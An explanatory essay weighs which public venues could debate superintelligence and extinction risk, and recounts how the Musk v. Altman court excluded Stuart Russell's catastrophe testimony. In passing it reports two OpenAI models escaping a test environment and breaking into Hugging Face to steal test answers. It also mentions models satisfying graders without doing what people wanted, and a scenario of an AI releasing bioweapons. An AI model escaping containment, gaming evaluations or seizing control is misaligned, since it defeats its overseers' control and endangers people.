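# Public venues for debating superintelligence and existential risk

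## Superintelligence, survival risk and what a public venue can do

Superintelligence is AI that is better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies are trying to, and some of the researchers who know the technology best think it could end human life. Whether anyone should build it, and how much danger to accept in trying, are questions that concern everyone. People have tried to raise them in courtrooms, government agencies, parliaments, citizens' assemblies and lecture halls. Each has its own rules about who may speak and what is relevant, and those rules often prevent the questions from being heard.

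In the spring of 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told lawyers in a federal courtroom in Oakland, California, to stop arguing about the future of humanity. The case was Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, a fellow founder of the AI company OpenAI, over its change from a nonprofit into a business. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, according to *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026). She added that a federal court might hold that trial "one day". The jury later rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

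Where such a trial or a debate on the same subject could take place depends on what people would be arguing about and what each kind of venue can do.

### The basic terms

An existential risk, or "survival risk" in plainer terms, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. The second half of the definition matters because some of the people who worry most do not expect everyone to die soon. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that we will probably not all be dead in a couple of years. But unless AI companies slow down substantially, Kokotajlo expects humans to lose control to misaligned AIs, meaning systems whose aims differ from the ones their makers intended. If people could never regain control, that would be an existential catastrophe even if most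 of them were still alive.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A venue is any body or event with a procedure for hearing a question, whether or not it can decide the question.

Public deliberation is an open exchange of reasons and evidence among people who may change their minds. Lobbying does not qualify, because lobbyists arrive with their minds made up, and neither does polling. In five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, 2026). Each pollster worded the question differently, which probably accounts for some of the spread. The polls show widespread unease, but not what the same people would think after a weekend of hearing the best case on each side.

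### Why some experts fear it and others do not

The fear starts with AI that does AI research. Once a company's systems can replace its researchers, they can design better systems, which can design better ones again. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and a very fast version an intelligence explosion. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories saw a real risk that capabilities would then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems.

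Control is hard because developers shape a model's behaviour indirectly, by rewarding outputs that a grader scores highly, and a model can learn to satisfy the grader without doing what people wanted. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting humans control a superintelligence. The remaining hope is that AIs will work out the solution themselves during the intelligence explosion.

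The last step, from loss of control to death, does not require malice. An AI that has its own aims and plans better than people do has a reason to remove anyone who might switch it off. Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026) quotes one ending of the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, in which an AI silently spreads biological weapons through major cities and then sets them off.

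Doubters dispute different steps of this argument. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts the explosion. The fast version would fit about ten years of progress into six months, which would require AIs to keep getting more out of a fixed pool of computing power and data over many orders of magnitude. Erdil told Patel that the evidence does not justify much confidence in that. The economics blogger Noah Smith has published a guest essay by Ramez Naam arguing that no explosion is imminent. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) now suspects that the explosion is the wrong thing to argue about. Others judge by their own work, including one reader who uses AI every day and objected that nothing there looks like the start of an explosion. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) partly agreed, saying that current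 models lack some basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

Some people accept that AI will become very powerful but doubt that it will threaten human survival. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), some members of a standing panel expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules before any AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagreed about how such systems would treat us, and about how reassuring it is that today's models mostly seem nice.

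A blunter objection is that warnings of extinction are advertising. Wennerberg reports that the technology critic Paris Marx has described the apocalypse as a "science fictional storyline" that makes the companies' products sound powerful and draws attention away from ordinary harms. When Wennerberg asked at a Marx book talk why campaigners against data centres and campaigners against extinction have so little to do with each other, the audience laughed. Marx's objection has some force against a chief executive with shares to sell, but much less against Kokotajlo, who works outside the companies and wants them to pause. Even a speaker with a motive to exaggerate may be right about the danger.

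### How soon, and how likely

AI in late 2026 can already do work that few people expected so soon. In November, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* (2026). AI is also speeding up its own development. After three months inside Anthropic, the independent evaluator METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

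That estimate was the largest reason for the new forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), the team behind *AI 2027*. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, which amounts to superintelligence, at 35% to 65% before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up by November was under 4% in even their most aggressive model. A surprise that large is a reason to take the new evidence seriously but also to treat the new dates as tentative, since METR studied one company and would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace.

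Other forecasters spread out on both sides:

- Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year.
- Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.
- Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces such AI before 2029, and has a median date of 2040 for full automation.
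- National security leaders gave 2032 as their best guess in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, though for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar that usually means AI about level with skilled humans.
- The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) put AGI in 2050, if it comes this century at all.

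The 2050 figure may already be out of date. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the autumn's advances. They expected that by the end of the year the best model would reliably complete software tasks that take a human expert about 3.4 hours, but a model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

Estimates of the danger differ even more than the dates do. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%, while the expert panel saw only a 0.3% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2030, rising to 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The panel defined a catastrophe as the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which is less severe than extinction, so the real gap is wider than the difference between these figures.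 Part of the gap comes from disagreement about how fast AI will progress. The median expert on the panel put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress by 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

Survey results also depend on who answers. In a large survey of AI researchers summarised in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), roughly 40% saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. A poll of people who lead AI safety organisations would probably produce higher numbers because, as one commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* explained, people who think AGI is far away seldom enter the field. Anyone choosing expert witnesses for a public debate will face the same selection bias.

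The spread in estimates may matter less than it appears to when deciding whether to hold such a debate. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that on either of their estimates, society needs a plan and does not have one. The people now in a position to make that plan are also divided. Amodei has called for a more moderate pace, while President Trump has rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Hendrix reports.

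### Five things a venue may be able to do

Five powers separate one kind of venue from another.

1. It may compel evidence, by ordering people to testify or hand over documents and punishing them if they refuse.
2. It may test evidence by questioning, so that a witness has to answer someone who is looking for the weak point.
3. It may admit ordinary people, giving those with no office or special expertise a part beyond watching.
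4. It may reach a decision: a verdict, a rule, a vote or a recommendation.
5. It may bind those who build AI, so that a frontier developer has to obey.

The power to compel evidence matters more here than in most public controversies because the companies hold so much of it. METR could measure Anthropic's pace because Anthropic let METR's staff in. No familiar kind of venue has all five powers in full.

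| Venue | Compel evidence | Test it by questioning | Admit ordinary people | Reach a decision | Bind developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Yes | Yes | As jurors, or as parties with a legal claim | Yes, on that claim | Only those in the case |
| Agency | Where a statute allows | Seldom in public | In writing | Yes, within its remit | Yes |
| Legislature | Yes | Yes, by members | Mostly by invitation | Yes, by vote | Yes, by passing a law |
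| Public lecture | No | From the floor | As audience and questioners | No | No |
| Citizens' assembly | No | Yes, with willing witnesses | Yes | Yes, as a recommendation | No |

A court comes closest. Its strength is cross-examination, in which a lawyer can hold witnesses to their earlier words, as Microsoft's lawyer did when he confronted Musk with a 2020 post (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). But a court answers only the legal question brought by someone with standing, meaning someone who has suffered a harm the court can recognise and remedy. Ordinary people also have the least say where a court could do most to restrain a developer, which is in granting an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. In the United States, a judge normally decides whether to grant one, and any jury is usually advisory, which means the judge may set its verdict aside.

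Agencies can bind a developer quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive suspending foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. An agency writing a general rule usually goes through notice and comment, in which it publishes a draft, accepts comments from anyone and must respond to the significant ones. Commenters usually cannot question the agency's experts or each other, though. An agency can also rule only on what its statute covers, so export officials have no authority to decide whether superintelligence should exist.

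A legislature can make binding rules for its own country. The US Congress can summon witnesses and pass a law that covers every developer within its jurisdiction. Kokotajlo testified on 30 September 2026 to a Senate subcommittee with a broad remit that includes disaster management and the census, according to an announcement by the AI Futures Project. However, committee members choose the witnesses and ask the questions, and most citizens can only watch. A hearing also has no binding force unless both chambers go on to pass a bill and, normally, the president signs it.

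The public lecture is at the other end, and it needs nobody's permission. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano gave three lectures in November 2026 to argue that pressing ahead at full speed carries a 50% chance of disaster. No judge could rule the subject out of order, but companies didn't have to send anyone to reply, and the audience made no decision.

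A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lot to mirror the population, which hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. It gives ordinary people more time and a larger role than any of the other venues, but it depends on other bodies to act on its recommendations. In 2017, Ireland's assembly of ninety-nine citizens and a judge recommended that the country's constitutional ban on abortion should not stay as it was. The members could not change the constitution themselves, but parliament took up their recommendation and called a referendum, and voters removed the ban in 2018. The extent to which those in power act on a deliberative body's recommendations, or at least answer them in public, is usually called uptake. Without it, an assembly on superintelligence could hear from many experts and still have no effect on what developers do.

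## Whether to ask the public, and which question to take where

The usual reason for involving the public in the debate on superintelligence is consent. A few companies are taking a risk with everyone's lives, including the lives of people who have never used a chatbot. *The perpetual technological cage*, a forum post by an opponent of building superintelligence without global agreement, says that "the risks will be shared by all, but the upside won't".

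The heads of the companies concede much of this. When a CBS interviewer asked Dario Amodei in November 2025 who had elected him and Sam Altman, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes, not by AI labs alone. Neither has stopped work to wait for such a decision. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) objects that no one voted for a project to replace people with machines, "nor would they if given the chance."

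A literal requirement of consent would let each of eight billion people veto a risk. Nobody could then run an airline or a power station, since both put strangers at some risk. The argument for consent instead supports a fair share in a collective decision. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), a paper on whether a superintelligence could rule legitimately, summarises two accounts of why people have a claim to such a share. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. The philosopher Thomas Christiano (not the AI researcher Paul Christiano) requires institutions to treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. A company might answer that both were writing about governments, whereas it is only doing research. That answer works for most research, but it is much weaker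 for a project that some of its own leaders think might kill everyone.

The other argument for asking the public is that knowing how to train neural networks doesn't qualify anyone to decide which risks are worth taking. Suppose everyone agreed that superintelligence had a 10% chance of causing human extinction, which is roughly what many experts think according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). With about eight billion people alive, that is an expected 800 million deaths, not counting anyone not yet born. Someone with a fatal illness that superintelligence might cure could still want to go ahead, while a parent of small children might refuse even if the risk were 1%. They want different things, and neither has made a mistake that a computer scientist could correct.

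### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known demand for public consent is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it will be done safely and controllably, and until there is strong public buy-in. *Pacing the Frontier*, the 2026 statement by employees of frontier developers, does not make public support a condition. It asks only that the US government support work on the tools for slowing down. Zvi Mowshowitz reprints its full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026).

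The signatories of the 2025 statement agree on little else. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, lists among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. Tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

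No head of a US frontier developer signed. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* that he invited all of them. He told O'Brien that he had not expected them to sign, because they were stuck in a race. Someone at one of the top companies told Tegmark that he would have signed if he had not feared the professional consequences.

Others declined because they objected to the statement itself. In the comments under Tegmark's post, an OpenAI employee whom other commenters call Boaz found the text too vague to turn into law, because people have no agreed definition of superintelligence or of what counts as working on it rather than on AI in general. Boaz also expected a prohibition to drive development into secrecy. The policy writer Dean Ball disliked the safety condition. According to Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building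 Superintelligence For Now*, Ball would have kept quiet about a plain "we shouldn't do this ever", but could not see how research would continue under a rule of "until proven safe". Nine months later Ball, by then at OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

One commenter would happily have signed the statement if it had left out the final words about buy-in. After decades in California, this person was sceptical of direct democracy, and noted that the smallpox vaccine and seat-belt laws were once unpopular. Another commenter replied that the clause requires only "some mechanism" for a collective say, which need not be a referendum. But the statement doesn't name the mechanism, and the choice matters a great deal. The institute released the statement with a US poll in which 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Anthony Aguirre,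 who runs the institute, described this as having asked humanity (Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*), but a national poll from a group campaigning for a ban falls far short of that.

### Objections to asking

One objection to letting the public decide is that most people don't know enough. The philosopher Jason Brennan argued in *Against Democracy* (2016) that citizens have a right to competent government and that most voters are too ill-informed to provide it. This objection seems especially hard to answer for superintelligence. The former OpenAI board member Helen Toner told Congress in 2024 that public discussion often treats human-level AI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while engineers are seriously trying to build it (*Making AI Inevitable* (2025)).

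*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* sets out two replies from deliberative theorists. Hélène Landemore argues that a group of people who think in different ways can outperform individual experts by deliberating. Daniel Viehoff argues that expertise gives nobody political authority, even when experts know more. Landemore's claim is hard to believe for a question like whether a test can detect deception in a model, because different ways of thinking help little if nobody in the group can interpret the results. Viehoff's argument doesn't depend on the public being clever, but it doesn't fully answer Brennan's complaint, because people still need to understand what they are choosing. That is a reason to prefer an assembly that hears evidence over a poll.

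Time may be a bigger problem than ignorance. Fortune (2026) reported that by September 2026 OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for each day its human researchers worked. Ireland's referendum on abortion came about a year after its assembly's recommendation. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, sees some benefit in the delay, because deliberation might slow things down just enough for people to reach legitimate and safe decisions. But an assembly won't slow developers down unless a government makes them wait for the result.

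A better answer is to deliberate about questions that won't go out of date with the next model, such as how much risk of extinction people would accept in return for curing cancer. AI could also shorten deliberation by translating, summarising and moderating. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, sees promise in this but warns that most existing platforms amount to an engineers' democracy, with improved surveys but little deliberation.

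Even a quick and well-informed debate in one country cannot bind another. Ball and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan argued that stopping superintelligence everywhere would take a global organisation with "essentially unchecked power", which they considered worse. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, reply that the race resembles a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but each is tempted to leave and catch a hare alone. If a country scores 3 points when both it and its rival slow down, 2 when it races whatever the rival does, and 0 when it slows down alone, it does best to slow down whenever it thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Countries in that position need assurance about their rivals more than they need a world government, and Landemore and Tang would provide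 that assurance through verification and a witness whom all sides find credible.

The reply fails if a government would rather win than slow down together. If that government gets 4 points for racing while its rival holds back, racing is its best choice whatever the rival does. President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI, wins" sounds more like this second game.

Openness also carries risks, since a witness who explains in public how a model could help someone make a pathogen may teach a listener who wants to make one. Most of the debate does not need such detail. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gives readers enough detail to judge how alarming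 this was without explaining how to repeat it. Courts and legislatures can hear the more dangerous details in closed session. But someone must decide what is too dangerous to publish, and developers have an interest in withholding more than necessary. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that democratic decisions are impossible when the public and policymakers lack the information to make them.

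Well-funded groups could also capture the process. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), by the political scientist David Altman, describes advocacy groups that use AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) reports that OpenAI has entered California's ballot-initiative process. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that when any rich interest group can automate participation at no cost, participation "has effectively been abolished". It proposes verifying that public comments come from real people.

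Selecting participants by lot gives more protection, because a company cannot fill the room with its supporters. It can still influence who testifies and how the organisers word the question. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises AI builders' story that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can keep everyone safe from it. An assembly that started from that story would discuss how to build superintelligence but not whether to build it. Campaigners for a ban could slant the question just as easily. Daniel Kokotajlo remembers colleagues at OpenAI saying that they needed to "sell the public on AGI" so that people would let them build it. If such a campaign succeeded, it would also produce a kind of public buy-in.

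A debate held too early might produce a bad rule that nobody removes. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* accepts that a ban can outlast the reasons for it, citing nuclear power as an example, but argues that later politicians can lift any ban once scientists and the public change their minds. Extinction cannot be undone, which is a strong argument for caution, but delay has drawbacks too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a postponement that could last decades, and acknowledges that the world would forgo useful AI and run some risk of authoritarian rule. An expiry date would reduce the danger of keeping an outdated rule, since legislators would have to reopen the debate to renew it.

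### Splitting the question

Several of these objections apply to only part of the question. Public ignorance matters most when the question is whether people can control an AI, and foreign rivals when it is whether anyone can stop one. It therefore helps to split a question into its parts before choosing where to take it. For example, "May a company train a system more capable than today's best?" contains at least four separate questions.

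| Part | What someone has to answer | Where to take it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Could the developer control the system? | Independent evaluators or an expert inquiry, backed by a body that can compel evidence |
| Value | What chance of disaster is acceptable, and for what benefit? | A citizens' assembly, then a legislature |
| Law | Does an existing law forbid the training? | A court, or the agency that applies the law |
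| Enforcement | Who could stop the company and its rivals? | National governments, acting together where rivals are abroad |

The question of fact needs people who have access to the company's internal information and are free to report bad news. A poll would measure only impressions, and the developer is a poor judge of its own case. After the Hugging Face break-in, several outside experts told Fortune that OpenAI may have crossed the "critical" threshold at which it had pledged to pause development. Nolan reports that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had done so. Expert bodies can also go wrong by hiding their disagreements. *Making AI Inevitable* describes how the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, presented a 2023 warning about extinction as the uniform view of experts who were deeply divided. An inquiry would be more useful if it reported the range of estimates and why they differ.

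Technical bodies tend to overlook the question of whether human-level AI is worth building. As *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) points out, researchers who ask how to align it have already assumed that someone should build it. Landemore and Tang see a related problem with the outside evaluators whom developers have begun to admit. These evaluators judge systems against risk thresholds that the developers define, so they may truthfully report that a model stayed below a limit that nobody outside the company helped set. An assembly could recommend the limit instead, but it would also need to recommend what to do if experts cannot tell whether the risk is 1% or 20%. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* puts the burden on developers to show that the risk is manageable. A body that put the burden on their critics could reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

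A court is the right place to find out whether a law already forbids the training. Several US states now have laws on frontier AI safety, and in September 2026 the sponsors of three of them warned that AI agents had already hacked real companies (New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026)). But if no existing law covers the training, the company wins, and the public may mistake a ruling that the system is legal for a finding that it is safe. An assembly can recommend what the law should be, but its reading of what the law already requires is not binding.

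Public opinion alone has a poor record on enforcement. In March 2023, Tegmark's institute called for a temporary pause in developing more powerful models, and no major AI company complied. O'Brien notes that Elon Musk, the call's most prominent signatory, was quietly founding an AI company at the time. By September 2026, the people running the AI labs were asking for outside restraint, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes, and OpenAI was calling for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. According to Nolan, the companies want government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold them all to the same rules at the same time.

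Governments already have some of the necessary power. The export-control directive of June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend two models entirely for several weeks, and officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models, with few rules or explanations. But those orders restricted who could use the models, and a company can train a more capable system without offering it to anyone. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype OpenAI had never intended to release.

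## Raising extinction risk in a lawsuit about something else

Elon Musk's complaint in *Musk v. Altman* was about a charity, and nobody in the case asked the court to decide whether anyone should build superintelligence. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million when it was a nonprofit, and he accused Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning it into a business and getting rich from it. The founders had set up the charity partly because they thought AI was dangerous, so Musk's lawyers wanted the jury to hear evidence of the danger. The judge admitted some of that evidence but excluded the part about catastrophe.

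### Why the danger of AI came into it

Two claims against OpenAI and its leaders reached the jury: breach of charitable trust (accepting money for a charitable purpose and then using it for something else) and unjust enrichment (profiting from a wrong at someone else's expense). According to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, the judge and jury had to decide whether Altman and Brockman's messages to Musk had created a charitable trust. If so, they had to decide whether the two men violated it by restructuring OpenAI so that the nonprofit's board no longer had sole control of the business. Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach by investing.

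Musk wanted up to $150 billion to go to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He also wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their posts and the for-profit company dismantled.

A jury could decide all of this without deciding whether AI threatens humanity. The danger was still relevant because of the alleged trust's purpose. If Musk gave his money to support safe AGI development, jurors needed some idea of what could go wrong before they could judge whether pursuing profit violated that purpose.

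OpenAI's own charter made the same link, promising to put safety research first and avoid a dangerous race. In April 2025 twelve former employees raised the charter in an amicus ("friend of the court") filing, which lets people who are not parties to a case put an argument to the judge if the judge agrees to receive it. The jury doesn't normally see such filings. One of the former employees, Markov, called the charter "a smoke screen" that attracted idealistic staff and did nothing to check OpenAI's growth, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI answered that its mission would stay the same.

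### What evidence has to get through

Evidence in a US federal trial has to pass several tests, and testimony about extinction can fail any of them.

The first is relevance. Evidence has to make some fact that matters to the legal claim more or less likely. Even a real danger from AI would be irrelevant to a dispute over OpenAI's office lease.

Expert witnesses then face a test of reliability under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which the Supreme Court interpreted in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Ordinary witnesses mostly have to stick to what they saw and did. Experts may offer opinions on their subject, but only if the judge finds that they are qualified and used a sound method. The judge is supposed to leave the question of whether the opinion is correct to the jurors, who decide after hearing the other side challenge it.

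Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude even relevant and reliable evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Evidence is unfairly prejudicial if it pushes jurors to decide for a bad reason, such as fear.

Courts also generally bar hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that what it asserts is true, because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. The rule has many exceptions. Experts may also rely on other people's work in forming their own opinions, but they may not simply pass that work on.

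### Russell's four opinions

Musk's only AI expert was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook. OpenAI asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to exclude him. Its lawyers called him a "prominent AI doomer" whose views were speculative and alarmist, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*.

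Russell summarised his evidence as four opinions. The judge admitted three of them on 25 March 2026, in *Pretrial Order No. 2* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

| Russell's opinion | OpenAI's objection | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| AI is powerful and will transform society | Irrelevant and prejudicial | Admitted |
| Unless people learn to understand and control it better, AI carries substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and wider social harm | Irrelevant and prejudicial | Admitted |
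| Companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue AGI in spite of the risks | Also rests on Russell's word and an anonymous news article | Admitted |
| If nobody deals with the risks adequately, they could become catastrophic | Also speculative and unreliable | Excluded |

OpenAI had pointed out that Russell offered no opinion on its safety practices. Gonzalez Rogers thought his evidence was still relevant, because general testimony about the risks could help jurors decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. She also didn't think the testimony would be unfair to OpenAI, given that Musk had started a for-profit AI company too. She found that Russell's nearly fifty years in the field and his evidence of massive private investment were enough to support his third opinion.

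The judge rejected the fourth opinion because of its estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Russell had cited other people's estimates, and OpenAI complained that he had not analysed them himself. Musk's side then confirmed that Russell did not adopt them as his own, so the judge, quoting an earlier case, called him "a conduit or transmitter for testimonial hearsay". She added that the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed the opinion's value "to the extent it relies on unsupported assertions of such probabilities".

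Her ruling is broader than those last words. Russell's summary of the fourth opinion contains no number, so she could have excluded the borrowed probabilities and still let him tell jurors that neglected risks might become catastrophic. Perhaps she thought little would be left to support the word "catastrophic", but she gave no reason in the order.

### The 1% to 3% figure

At a hearing on 13 March, OpenAI's lawyer told the judge that Russell had put the existential risk from AGI at 1% to 3% a year over ten years, Local News Matters reported. Compounded over the decade, the chance of catastrophe would be about 9.6% at the lower rate (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and 26.3% at the higher one (1 − 0.97¹⁰).

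These totals are close to estimates from well-known people in AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton has said 10% to 20% and Musk has gone as high as 20%, which is not far from Amodei's 25%. The match is probably not a coincidence. Spreading a total risk of 10% to 25% evenly over ten years gives about 1% to 3% a year, so the disputed range may be little more than other people's guesses converted into an annual rate. Musk's lawyers seemed to accept something like this when they told the judge that they were not trying to quantify the risk and had cited industry leaders' estimates only to support Russell's view that a risk existed.

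If the jury had heard the figure, OpenAI's lawyer would have asked how Russell arrived at it, and he could not have defended someone else's reasoning. In a deposition (sworn questioning before trial) on 2 December 2025, a lawyer asked him whether there was any scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction. Russell said that it was very difficult, partly because we don't understand how these systems work. He didn't know where the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of 25% came from, except that it was Acemoglu's best guess, so nobody in court could vouch for the numbers. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes the exchange.

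In the same order, Gonzalez Rogers admitted a rough estimate that between 50% and 75% of OpenAI's value came from Musk's contributions. OpenAI objected that Paul Wazzan, Musk's expert on damages, had followed no accepted method in producing it. But the estimate was Wazzan's own, and he explained the factors behind it, including Musk's share of the early funding and the stake Musk would have had under a 2017 proposal. OpenAI also accused him of cherry-picking these factors. The judge treated that accusation as a reason for jurors to give the estimate less weight, not as a reason to exclude it.

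An AI researcher who gave reasons for a personal estimate of extinction risk might therefore have passed the reliability test, but Rule 403 would have been harder to satisfy. OpenAI's lawyer argued that the testimony might make jurors worry about themselves and their families. A better method would not have eased that worry and, if anything, would have increased it by making the estimate more convincing.

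### What the jury heard anyway

Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, tried again before the jurors came in on the morning of 30 April. "We all could die because of AI," he told the judge, calling it ironic to keep the jury from understanding risks that scientists accept. She replied that Russell could testify to the risks she had found credible, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026).

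Gonzalez Rogers found it ironic that Musk, "despite these risks", was creating a company in the same field, according to Associated Press' *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney in trial over company's evolution* (2026). She said people did not want to put the future of humanity into his hands either. In the same exchange, she said a federal court might one day hold a trial on the safety risks of AI. That remark gives campaigners little to rely on, because she did not say who could bring such a case or under what law, and no later court has to follow an aside.

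The jurors still heard about extinction, but from Musk rather than the scientist. Explaining why he had wanted a charitable AI lab, Musk testified that AI might cure every disease and make everyone wealthy, "but it could also kill everyone". *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he also told them AI would be smarter than any human as soon as next year. Musk could say this because he was not testifying as an expert. His fears helped explain why he had founded a nonprofit, which was part of what the jury had to judge, and a witness's account of his own motives doesn't have to pass a test of scientific method.

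Russell testified on 4 May at a rate of $5,000 an hour. He discussed discrimination, job losses, misinformation and the psychosis that some chatbot users develop. He also told the jury about misaligned AI and the "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety", according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026). He expected the first company to develop AGI to gain a large and growing lead over its rivals. He came closest to the excluded subject when he said that this winner-take-all struggle was itself threatening humanity.

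### The verdict and the appeal

None of this testimony affected the outcome, because Musk had sued too late. The law gave him three years to bring his claim for breach of charitable trust, and he filed the case in August 2024. OpenAI argued that the three years had started long before, since his direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete until 2023, when OpenAI took $10 billion from Microsoft and removed the cap on investors' profits, or at least that he did not know of it until then. Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to dismiss the case on this ground before trial, because the answer depended on disputed facts, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

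On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had missed the deadline. This was the first question on the verdict form, so they did not answer the others. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict at once and dismissed the claims.

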